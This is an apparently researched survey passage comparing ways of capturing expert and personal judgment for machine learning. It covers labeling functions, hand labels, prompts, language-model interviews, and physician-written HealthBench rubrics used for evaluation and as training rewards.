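The functions produced 67 times as many labels but less than twice the F1, so each hand label was far more useful than each automatic one. The functions still achieved the higher F1 because data sheets are unusually suited to rules. A heading that reads "maximum voltage" identifies everything beneath it, whereas few expert judgments come with such explicit cues. More than half of the functions used the layout of a table, such as the words in the same row or column as a number.

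### Marking the reason or recognizing the rule

Writing labeling functions requires programming, which many experts can't do. *Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen, Ge and colleagues, 2020) introduces Ruler, a system meant to remove this obstacle. The user labels a document and marks the words that justify the label. In a favorable book review, for example, the user marks "book" and "great", adds "great" to a list of positive adjectives, and links the two words. Ruler then suggests rules of varying breadth, such as "the word *book* with any positive adjective" or "any product with any positive adjective", and the user accepts the ones that seem right.

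Ten data scientists spent 30 minutes with Ruler and 30 minutes writing ordinary functions for Snorkel. Their two tasks were detecting spam comments and judging whether product reviews were positive. The resulting classifiers did not differ significantly. Participants found Ruler easier to use but felt it let them express less. A study with ten people could easily miss a moderate difference in accuracy. The participants also had an average of 12 years' programming experience, so the study can't show how much Ruler would help an expert who has never programmed.

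In Ruler, the expert first labels a case and then points to the words that justify the label. That is easier than thinking of a rule in the abstract, and it gives the receiver more than a label alone. But it works only if the expert can tell which words mattered. The shoppers who chose stockings by position, for example, would have wrongly pointed to the fabric.

In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020), Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues asked people only to recognize good rules. They point out that experts soon run out of ideas for rules and often need to come across the right document to think of another. For example, someone sorting online discussions by topic might realize that the name "Salman Rushdie" suggests atheism only after reading a post that mentions him.

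Their system generates thousands of candidate rules automatically, each linking one word to one label. It shows them to a person one at a time, and the person says whether each is useful. It learns from the answers which candidates to show next. Nine people with computer science backgrounds tried it on reviews of products and films:

| | Amazon product reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to judge a rule | 4.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
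| Median time to label a review | 7.9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Labels needed to match 200 judged rules | About 600 | More than 1,000 |

At the average times, which are somewhat longer than the medians, 200 rules would take 28 minutes for the product reviews, and 600 labels would take 103 minutes. For the film reviews, the rules would take 20 minutes and the labels nearly 7 hours. The real gap may be larger, because the labels in the comparison were all correct, whereas people who labeled the film reviews got about 9% of them wrong.

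The result agrees with Reilly and Doherty's finding that judges recognize their own policies better than they describe them. The system is limited, though, because it only suggests rules based on single words, such as "terrible". Whether a review is positive depends heavily on such words, but if an expert's judgment depends on how several facts fit together, the system will never suggest the right rule. Boecking and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable rules may be hard to generate for some tasks and kinds of data.

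### Why labeling won in 2000

The older study, Ngai and Yarowsky's *Rule Writing or Annotation* (2000), compared the two methods on marking simple noun phrases in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For example, "New York Friday" should be marked as two phrases, "New York" and "Friday". Seven graduate students labeled sentences, and 17 advanced computer science students wrote rules. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly marked sentences.

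The students used *active learning*, in which the program chooses the cases it would learn most from. Three versions of the program, trained on different parts of the data, labeled the remaining sentences, and the students then labeled the 50 sentences where the versions' labels differed most. They repeated this ten times, taking about 17 minutes per batch. In a separate simulation, active learning roughly halved the number of sentences needed to reach a given level of performance.

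Labeling did better than rule writing at every amount of time that Ngai and Yarowsky measured, even though they gave the rule writers several advantages. The difference was statistically significant up to at least two and a half hours. The comparison used only the best six of the 17 rule writers, all native English speakers, but included all seven labelers, two of whom were not native speakers.

There are at least three plausible reasons why this result differs from Snorkel's:

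- **Labels carried more information.** A sentence took about 20 seconds and usually contained several phrases to mark. In the Snorkel study, 10 seconds bought one verdict, and it was nearly always no.
- **The labelers worked on useful cases.** Active learning selected sentences that the program found difficult, whereas Snorkel's comparison used a random sample.
- **The rules had to do all the work.** Ngai and Yarowsky applied the rules directly, one after another, with no classifier to extend them to new cases.

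The last difference also affects how people can work together. In an ordered list, each rule changes the input to the next, so adding a rule can break an earlier one. Ngai and Yarowsky note that one person can hardly continue another's list, whereas anyone can add labeled sentences to a shared set. Labeling functions remove much of this difficulty because each votes on the original case, independently of the others' results, which is how Snorkel could pool 125 functions from 14 people.

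Labels still have some advantages. A labeler can work for months without remembering earlier decisions, and better learning methods can later use the same labels. The rule writers' scores also varied more than the labelers', as they did at the Snorkel workshop, so an organization that can't tell in advance who will write good rules takes less risk by collecting labels.

### Ten labels per category

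By the early 2020s, developers built classifiers by fine-tuning language models already trained on large amounts of text, instead of training from scratch. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that this change had removed most of the advantage of weak supervision.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that supposedly label-free methods relied on a set of correct labels, which developers used for decisions such as when to stop training. Without those labels, the trained models did about as well as the labeling functions' own votes, or worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained models only on the correct labels, this beat every weak supervision method in almost all cases on eight standard datasets.

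The standard sets contained hundreds or thousands of correct labels, but on most text classification tasks, about 10 per category were enough to outperform one of the best weak supervision methods. With fewer than five per category, the labeling functions still performed better. At the Snorkel workshop's speed of 10 seconds per label, 10 labels in each of two categories would take under four minutes.

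This is probably because the language model had already learned much of the information in the labeling functions. An expert no longer has to specify that "terrible" suggests a negative film review. In support of this, Zhu and colleagues found that models with more pretraining were less likely to reproduce the functions' mistakes. The same explanation would account for why Snorkel's 2,500 labels helped so little, since that classifier started with far less knowledge of English.

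Zhu and colleagues also tried training on the functions' labels first and then on the correct labels. This did better than either method alone when correct labels were scarce. With 50 correct labels per category, however, starting with the functions' labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The correct labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the functions, and much less when more than 70% agreed. An expert who has already written rules should therefore spend labeling time on cases the rules get wrong.

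### The reply to the critique

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments and got the same results on the old datasets. Zhang and colleagues argued that those datasets were too easy, with few categories, little need for specialist knowledge and sometimes badly written functions. They assembled harder ones and measured the *crossover point*, the number of correct labels at which training on labels alone performs as well as methods that also use functions. The crossover point was under 200 for four of the six older datasets they tested, but over 1,000 for two of the new ones, bank customers' questions and product reviews.

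The disagreement is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The banking task has 77 categories, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per category, close to where Zhu and colleagues put the crossover. The product reviews have 31 categories, or about 32 labels each, and there the functions did keep their advantage up to a higher number of labels per category. Zhang and colleagues mainly show that a small number of labels per category adds up to a large total when there are many categories.

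Writing functions also requires labeled examples. The function writers first studied up to 250 correctly labeled examples, and the models trained on labels alone were not given those examples. A crossover point measured in labels also leaves out the hours spent writing functions, and the banking task used 209 of them.

The dataset closest to expert elicitation consists of sentences from websites' terms of service, and the task is to identify eight kinds of clause that may be unfair under European consumer law. A law graduate student wrote the labeling functions after looking at 24 examples. A model trained only on labels was still about 5 percentage points behind the one that used the functions, even with all 200 available labels.

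Over 90% of the sentences belong to a single category. If the 200 labeled sentences have the same mix, fewer than 20 contain any of the eight kinds, which is about two or three examples of each. A random sample might include no clauses that limit liability, but a lawyer can describe such a clause in one line. Rare categories give rules an advantage for the same reason that rare cues did in Goldberg's profiles of psychiatric patients.

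Functions are also easier to reuse than hand labels. Zhang and colleagues applied functions written for English voice commands to other languages by translating the commands into English first. If a clinic changes its definition of "urgent", the nurse can edit a function in a minute and relabel every old message automatically, instead of going through the messages again by hand. Tests with fixed categories don't measure this advantage, but definitions change often in real projects.

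### Functions written by language models

Comparisons between hours of rule writing and hours of labeling are now largely out of date, because a person no longer has to write the functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes a system that prompts code-writing language models, such as OpenAI's Codex, to write them. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write rules about words, then adds functions that use statistics of the whole text collection or a pretrained model's representation of meaning. An expert can read a rule about words and object to it, but would find it much harder to check a function that uses a pretrained model's representation.

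A language model can also derive rules from the expert's labels. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) includes a prompt for deriving keyword rules from labeled sentences. Each rule may contain at most ten keywords or patterns, which are meant to generalize. The soybean program similarly derived rules from diagnosed plants, but a language model can also use knowledge from outside the examples. From one message about a sore calf, it could propose a rule that also covers swelling, warmth and redness. The expert would still have to check that the added words match their own judgment and not just the textbook.

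Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, combine labeling functions and hand labels in one system. Users set up functions by filling in words and options, without writing code. Active learning then picks out texts where the functions disagree or the model is unsure, and a language model helps the user correct the labels and improve the functions. In their tests, the system was at least as accurate as hand labeling, Snorkel or labeling by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and took much less time. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the last comparison is weak evidence about the language models of 2026. The reason for keeping hand labels is more durable: a software engineer interviewed before the system was built said that people still need to edit individual labels to be sure of their quality.

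The language model can also replace the labeling functions. A developer can ask it directly whether an article describes two people as married, or whether a comment is spam, and current models answer such questions well from a one-sentence instruction. Most tasks in the Snorkel, Ruler and Interactive Weak Supervision studies were of this kind. The studies tested how quickly people could give a computer common knowledge, which language models already contain.

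An expert's time is now better spent on information the model can't already have. A model can write the calf rule without the nurse's help, because the rule is in any medical textbook. It has no way of telling that this clinic phones its older patients about even minor complaints, or that one surgeon's patients always report more pain. The nurse could state the clinic's phoning practice in a sentence, but the pattern among the surgeon's patients might emerge only when the nurse's labels kept conflicting with a rule that looked sensible.

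## Personal comment filters built from labels, rules and prompts

A language model also can't have learned a particular person's taste in advance. Two people who run similar video channels may disagree about whether a rude joke about a politician should stay up, and each is the only authority on what belongs on their own page. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people each express such preferences in three forms.

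The participants were students at two US universities who knew little or nothing about programming. They imagined being YouTube creators whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", and these verdicts became the test for everything that person built afterwards. They then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each of three systems, in random order:

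- The *label* system showed comments for the participant to keep or remove, and trained a simple classifier on the verdicts. It used active learning to choose each new batch of comments.
- The *rule* system removed any comment that matched the participant's lists of phrases. A rule might require an insult and the name of a political party, with an exception for comments about gun rights. The system suggested synonyms and could catch altered spellings.
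- The *prompt* system sent the participant's description of unwanted comments to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which decided about each comment. Participants could add example comments or have the model reword the description.

A description such as "remove personal attacks" is closer to a principle than to a heuristic.

### More comments caught, more removed by mistake

These are the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

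| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | 0.074 | 0.205* | 0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | 0.001 | −0.023 | 0.232* | 0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | 0.097* | −0.027 | 0.036 |

Prompts had the best F1, almost entirely because of their higher recall. Rules were more precise than labels and about as precise as prompts.

The accuracy column shows that the three kinds of filter made about the same number of mistakes. On average, participants wanted 35 of the 100 test comments removed. The prompt filter caught roughly eight more of those 35 than the rule filter did, so it must also have removed roughly eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. This gives the prompt filter a higher F1 score, because F1 does not count comments correctly left alone.

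Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the person. One participant thought letting an unwanted comment through was far worse than losing a harmless one. Another wanted to keep seeing opinions they found infuriating, to avoid an echo chamber. When participants ranked the systems for use in real life, none ranked significantly higher than the others.

Participants read an average of 53 comments while building a prompt filter, against 127 for rules and 133 for labels. The scores don't measure this advantage, which matters to someone who wants a filter because the comments are upsetting.

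### Fast starts and slow corrections

Wang and colleagues saved a copy of each filter every 30 seconds. On average, the prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. The rule filters' recall kept rising for the full 15 minutes, and the label filters' recall rose more slowly.

The prompt filters' F1 lead over the rule filters therefore shrank, from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.133 after ten and 0.105 at the end. At that rate, the rule filters would have caught up in about another 20 minutes. But the standard errors are around 0.04, so the trend is uncertain, and it might not have continued. The lead over the label filters shrank less, from 0.159 to 0.141.

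Precision was hard to improve with any of the systems. People using rules or prompts tended to add new categories of unwanted comment, which raises recall, rather than narrow existing ones, which they found harder. Prompt users could see which prompt had removed a comment but often couldn't tell how to fix it. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best", apparently because of an instruction about harmful descriptions. Others couldn't get GPT-4 to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack, or a threat from a comment that only contained the word "shoot".

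### Matching the form to the preference

Some participants recognized unwanted comments on sight but had no clear idea what the comments had in common, and they found labeling easiest. One trusted the classifier to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves to describe it. Participants overall also rated labeling less frustrating and less mentally demanding than writing rules or prompts. This fits the collecting game, in which teachers who couldn't see an object's features did badly with words but lost little when they demonstrated.

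Prompts were easiest for people with a clear and general category in mind, such as calls for violence. One of them explained that a rule would have to list all thousand words they never wanted to see, whereas a prompt would need only ten for the model to generalize. Labeling annoyed these people because it took dozens of labels to convey a preference they could have stated in a sentence, and sometimes none of the comments they were shown were of the kind they wanted to remove. They also worried that the classifier would learn the wrong pattern. If the removed comments all happened to mention Texas, for example, it might start removing anything about Texas.

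Rules were easiest for avoiding a specific topic. A participant said that if a bombing had affected them personally, they would make a short list of words and hide every comment that contained one. A prompt might also hide comments on related subjects.

These matches come from 13 interviews and from written survey answers, so they are evidence of how easy people found each method, not of how accurate their filters were. People with vague preferences may have got better filters from prompts, even though they disliked writing them. Testing that would require assigning people clear or vague preferences, or at least grouping participants by how clear their preferences were at the start.

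### Rules and examples inside prompts

When their prompts stopped improving, many participants began writing rules or examples in the prompt box. Some listed forbidden words, expecting GPT-4 to catch variant spellings but not to generalize further. Others pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, and four people included more than five such examples. Examples didn't always work. One participant pasted in a comment they wanted removed, and the filter still let it through.

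*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) turned these improvised mixtures into a procedure. The user writes a short description and labels 20 comments, where possible ones on which the model's repeated predictions disagree. The language model uses the labels to draft criteria for what to catch and what to leave. When the user later finds a mistake, they can explain what is wrong and choose among several proposed changes to the criteria.

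In a test with 16 people, three rounds of such corrections raised the average F1 from 0.710 to 0.756. A fully automatic method that started from the same filter and used only the 20 labels reached 0.749, which was not significantly different with 100 test comments per person. Yet all 16 participants preferred making the corrections themselves, and they found the resulting changes easier to understand. The explanations evidently gave them a sense of control.

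Ten YouTube creators then used the system for three weeks, which is much closer to real use than a 15-minute session. They built 41 filters, for purposes such as catching conspiracy theories on a channel about natural disasters and finding questions about life in a wheelchair. Six were interested in continuing. The filters still failed when judging a comment required information outside it, such as what happened in the video.

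### The form and the software that reads it

The 2024 experiment paired each form with its usual kind of software. GPT-4 followed the prompts, a much simpler classifier learned from the labels, and the rule system applied the rules literally. Some of the prompt filters' recall must have come from what GPT-4 had already learned about insults and threats rather than from the participant. GPT-4 might also have done well with the labels as in-context examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other pairings, such as using rules as labeling functions to train a classifier. They also didn't include a filter with a generic instruction to remove toxic comments, which would have shown how much the participants' own words added.

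That version of GPT-4, which *Promptimizer*'s field trial also used, dates from 2023. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on applying the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. They gave the same model either written instructions (a policy of about 3,000 words) or examples (ten past decisions for each type of harmful post, plus ten safe posts).

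On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so the difference is about one wrongly flagged post. But with the examples, each decision cost 2.7 times as much for Gemini and 32 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, caught 92% of the harmful posts with examples and 67% with the policy, but its precision was lower with examples (0.31 against 0.42). Written descriptions had the higher recall in the comment filter experiment, so neither format always catches more. How detailed the written instructions are seems to matter more. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models only a short definition of each type of harm, the models flagged too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged and raised F1 by up to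 25%. The students' prompts may have removed too much for the same reason, since they listed categories but few exceptions.

These results also suggest that the comment filter experiment overstated how precise all three systems would be in ordinary use. Its comments came from a pool chosen so that an automatic toxicity scorer rated about half of them toxic. Gemini's precision was 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which were harmful, but 0.55 on random posts. A filter that looks precise on a pool with many unwanted comments will make many more wrong removals for each correct one in an ordinary comment section, where unwanted comments are rarer.

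The Bluesky comparison has its own bias. The example decisions came from Bluesky's moderation service, but the researchers supplied the correct answers, and they disagreed with the service on about 16% of the posts it had flagged. The examples therefore taught a slightly different standard from the one used for scoring. They also reflected a platform's standard rather than one person's taste. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, came closer to personal filters and found that a single example or definition can be enough to make a model block a new category or stop blocking an old one. But their cases came from public datasets of content such as spam and insults, which a model already recognizes, so they provide little evidence about more unusual tastes.

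### Having the model ask the questions

Writing a good prompt requires people to anticipate cases they haven't seen. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people instead. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: choosing online articles to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

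Each person spent five minutes on one method. GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up cases for a third group to judge. Another group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the article task only, two more groups labeled existing articles. GPT-4 then used each person's answers, paragraph or labels to predict their verdicts on new cases. Because the same model made the predictions for every method, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the comment filter experiment.

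The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Questioning scored higher than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons on this measure, and in 7 of 10 on a second measure that also rewarded speed.

Six out of ten is barely better than chance, so the case for questions rests on two narrower results. Yes-or-no questions did better than asking people to write a paragraph in all three tasks, although the difference was not significant in the stolen-bread task. In the article task, questioning did significantly better than labeling, even when the labeled articles were selected to cover a wide range of subjects. Open questions did best in that task. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

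When people answer a yes-or-no question such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", they accept or reject a proposed heuristic. They only have to recognize their own policy, which people also found easier than stating one in the studies of judges and of automatically suggested rules.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer interview with 400 people. Everyone first described a feed of posts they would like to see. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose and topics, and the tone and quality of its posts. The other half wrote a second description after reading a list of similar considerations. Each person then compared the two feeds built from their own answers.

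| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Only the interview produced a significant improvement. As with the colonoscopy surgeons, general advice about what to cover doesn't seem to help people notice what they have omitted, but a specific question does. One participant asked for news about "my community". When the interviewer asked which city or region that meant, the participant said northeast Ohio, which had presumably seemed too obvious to mention.

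Some of the improvement may come from rewriting rather than the interviews themselves, because a language model turned each interview into a long specification with graded examples of good and bad posts, while the other group's descriptions were used as written. The interviews could also elicit too many preferences. Several people found their new feed repetitive, and a *Star Wars* fan got posts unrelated to *Star Wars*, because too few of the available posts fitted all the stated preferences.

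One remedy is to ask the user questions only when a description is unclear. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many reasonable interpretations a phrase allows. An "original" essay, for example, could have new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. The system asks questions until the meaning is narrow enough, then writes an explicit rule in the form of a short program that scores each text. The user can inspect and reject the program.

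### Verdicts as the standard of success

The people in these studies were experts only on their own taste. They had no professional skill built up over years, and their judgments couldn't be checked against an outside fact, as those of Goldberg's psychologists could be against a patient's diagnosis. If a filter's decision differs from its owner's, the filter is wrong, provided the owner's judgments are reliable.

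In the comment filter experiment, those verdicts were labels, which should have favored the label system because it learned from the same kind of verdict. Prompts still scored higher, which makes their advantage more convincing. But nobody judged the same comment twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from participants' own inconsistency. People's criteria can also change while they grade, and a filter that followed a participant's newer view would have lost points against the older labels.

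Evidence is mixed on whether elicitation itself changes people's verdicts. Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions had shifted people's answers. Popowski and colleagues found that people became stricter after the interview. People who had only read instructions had 1.36 times the odds of giving a higher rating to posts in the original feed, compared with those who had been interviewed. If the interview made people clearer about what they wanted, labels collected beforehand would have been the wrong standard.

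When a stated rule and a verdict conflict, it isn't always obvious which to believe. One of Li's participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. That person had probably forgotten about universities, so the verdict is the better guide. But people's verdicts can also depend on things they wouldn't defend as reasons.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from a chatbot with how they rated 29,347 of its responses. The survey covered qualities such as factuality and creativity. Features it didn't cover, including length, formatting and refusals, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to capture those qualities.

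People who said they cared more about a quality tended to prefer models that other people saw as strong on it. But these stated priorities, such as a score for how much someone valued helpfulness, did not predict how much a person's ratings depended on length. Concrete requests like "make it shorter" were more informative about this preference. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings.

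Personal information of any kind improved predictions of which response a person would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared preferences improved them by 1.11. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which is very little to learn from. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Chen and colleagues had 530 of the same people compare a model fine-tuned on their own past ratings with one fine-tuned on everybody's. They reported only marginal gains from the personal version. People may differ more about what they want removed from their own pages. For half the comments in the filter experiment, at least a quarter of the participants' verdicts went against the majority.

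## Physicians' grading criteria for health conversations

No one has the final say on what counts as a good answer in medicine, the way people do when they filter their own comment sections. A company that wants a chatbot to answer health questions well therefore has to collect judgments from many physicians and combine them. One way is to use *rubric criteria*, which are written, weighted tests that a response to one particular request should pass.

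A criterion is a rule attached to a single case, which puts it between a heuristic and an example. For the patient whose calf feels tight six days after a knee replacement, a criterion might be "tells the patient to be seen today". The rule applies only to that message, so the nurse doesn't have to think about twelve-hour flights or patients whose scans came back clear. This removes much of the difficulty of writing heuristics, which is foreseeing exceptions. A criterion also records what made a reply good, which a label doesn't. But knowing how to answer the next message requires another list of criteria or a way to generalize from many lists.

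In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a collection of such criteria. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians practicing in 60 countries took part. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test for Chinese medical models, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

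### How a response earns points

For each HealthBench conversation, physicians wrote what a good response should contain and avoid, and gave each item between −10 and +10 points. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 apply to many. At least two physicians had to validate these shared criteria, which cover matters such as referring emergencies, asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty. The shared criteria are close to ordinary heuristics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. About 15% of the criteria in that study were shared, and about 30% described things to avoid.

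OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 does the grading. It reads the conversation, the response and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. The score is

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose the nurse writes three criteria for the message about the calf, and a chatbot's reply meets the first and third:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
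|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to be seen today | +10 | Yes |
| Says to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | +5 | No |
| Suggests massaging the calf | −8 | Yes |

The reply scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 0.13. Without the advice about massage, which could dislodge a clot, it would score 10/15, or 0.67. The penalty applies only because the nurse thought of massage, so a reply that recommended some other harmful remedy would lose no points.

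Adding up points also lets a response offset a serious omission with several small merits. *ClinConsensus* tries to limit this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria for its case. That rules out thin answers, but a response could still pass by meeting 10 minor criteria and missing the vital one.

The points are the least certain part of the system, because people are often poor at stating how much weight they give each consideration. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, and proposes generating criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This would make the criteria easier to justify, but guidelines contain only what the profession has already written down, so the method would lose whatever else the physicians knew.

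### How far physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians judge whether responses met the shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, which paired one response with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

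That agreement is weaker than it sounds. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would disagree on only 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives an agreement of just under 0.4.

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. It scored 0.709 on *macro F1*, the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met". OpenAI also compared physicians with each other, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on the same measure, depending on the conversation's theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test of GPT-4.1 and got 0.707.

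This doesn't make the model as good a judge as a physician. Physicians disagree with each other mostly about borderline responses, and a model could disagree with them just as often by making mistakes on clear ones. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest testing graders separately on the cases that divide physicians. Testing them on the cases where physicians agree would be just as informative.

A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so adjusting for strict and lenient physicians would correct little of the disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of physician, response and criterion, or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, and no two specialties differed significantly. Clearer criteria probably wouldn't help much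 either, because evaluative wording predicted disagreement only weakly.

Missing information made more difference. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They may agree that a response should admit when nobody knows the answer, but if a patient doesn't mention when an operation took place, each physician has to guess. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

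### What "the expert's judgment" can mean

Criteria reduce the need for tacit judgment but don't remove it. If a criterion reads "tells the patient to be seen urgently", each physician still has to decide whether "get this looked at soon" is urgent enough. Physicians can decide this differently even when they agree completely about what matters.

The right response to such disagreement depends on whether it is stable. If a physician would give a different verdict on another day, the difference is noise, and averaging several physicians' verdicts helps, as it did with Goldberg's psychologists. If physicians consistently disagree about particular cases, the average may be a policy that none of them holds. A developer would then have to choose whose judgment to follow, even after collecting more data.

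HealthBench's data can't show how much of the physicians' disagreement is noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. A majority vote doesn't help either, since 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study that suggests the noise could be large. When pathologists saw the same borderline breast biopsy again, they repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

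The physicians in this check were also given existing criteria, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether two physicians would write the same criteria for a conversation or give them the same points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a procedure for handling disagreement when criteria are written. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked them against medical evidence, and two more settled disputes. The wording had to match the strength of the evidence, with "suggestive of" for weak evidence and "diagnostic of" for strong.

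### Scores in 2026

OpenAI also reports scores on a difficult subset (HealthBench Hard) and on the shared criteria alone (HealthBench Consensus). It later added HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases in which a model must continue a conversation with a clinician. This table compares o3, a leading model of 2025, with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores come from charts OpenAI published in 2025 and from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

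| Version | o3 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 59.8 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 31.6 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| Consensus | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Professional | not measured | 68.2 | 64.7 |

The last column adjusts scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. On Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points for every extra 500 characters. Astra's answers there averaged 3,185 characters, so they lost (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47, or 3.5 points. On Consensus, the penalty is only 0.20 points. Extra length evidently raises scores much more when answers are graded on a long list of criteria written for one conversation than when they are graded on a few broad criteria.

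Scores on the full set have barely moved, and OpenAI believes that the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on it. Current models meet nearly all the shared criteria but earn less than 60% of the points on the full set, where most criteria apply to only one conversation each. Some of the missing points surely reflect real faults, but others probably come from criteria that a different physician wouldn't have included.

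OpenAI now recommends Professional for comparing the best models. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra first with 63.4 (the system card later corrected this to 64.7), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60.9 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.1. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Physicians' answers scored by physicians' criteria

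OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions themselves, so their criteria can be compared with their demonstrations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working without AI scored lowest. They could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models were ahead without their help. Lack of time doesn't seem to fully explain the physicians' lower scores, since GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access on Professional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

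So physicians include more in their criteria than in their own answers. The surgeons, by contrast, did more than they mentioned. Physicians may leave things out because they write briefly, or because listing what a reply needs is easier than writing one. They may also list items that they would skip in practice and that patients wouldn't miss. The scores don't show which of these explanations are right, but a model trained only on physicians' replies would learn to leave out the same things.

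### Criteria as a training reward

A score that a model can compute automatically can also serve as a reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria, and the training algorithm made answers that scored well more likely. The basic reward for an answer is

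r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. In their main experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and weighted them 0.9, so every weight is above zero and the reward runs from 0 to 1.

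They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, which suggests that fixed weights miss something that a judge can catch by looking at the whole answer. A separate test also gave little support to the weights, since models scored 37.2% when trained on criteria with importance labels and 38.8% when trained on criteria without them.

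Criteria written for each question gave better results than a single generic list, with items such as "response is concise", applied to every question. The generic criteria did not cover what a particular question required. The principles in a constitution are broader still, so they leave even more for the reader to work out.

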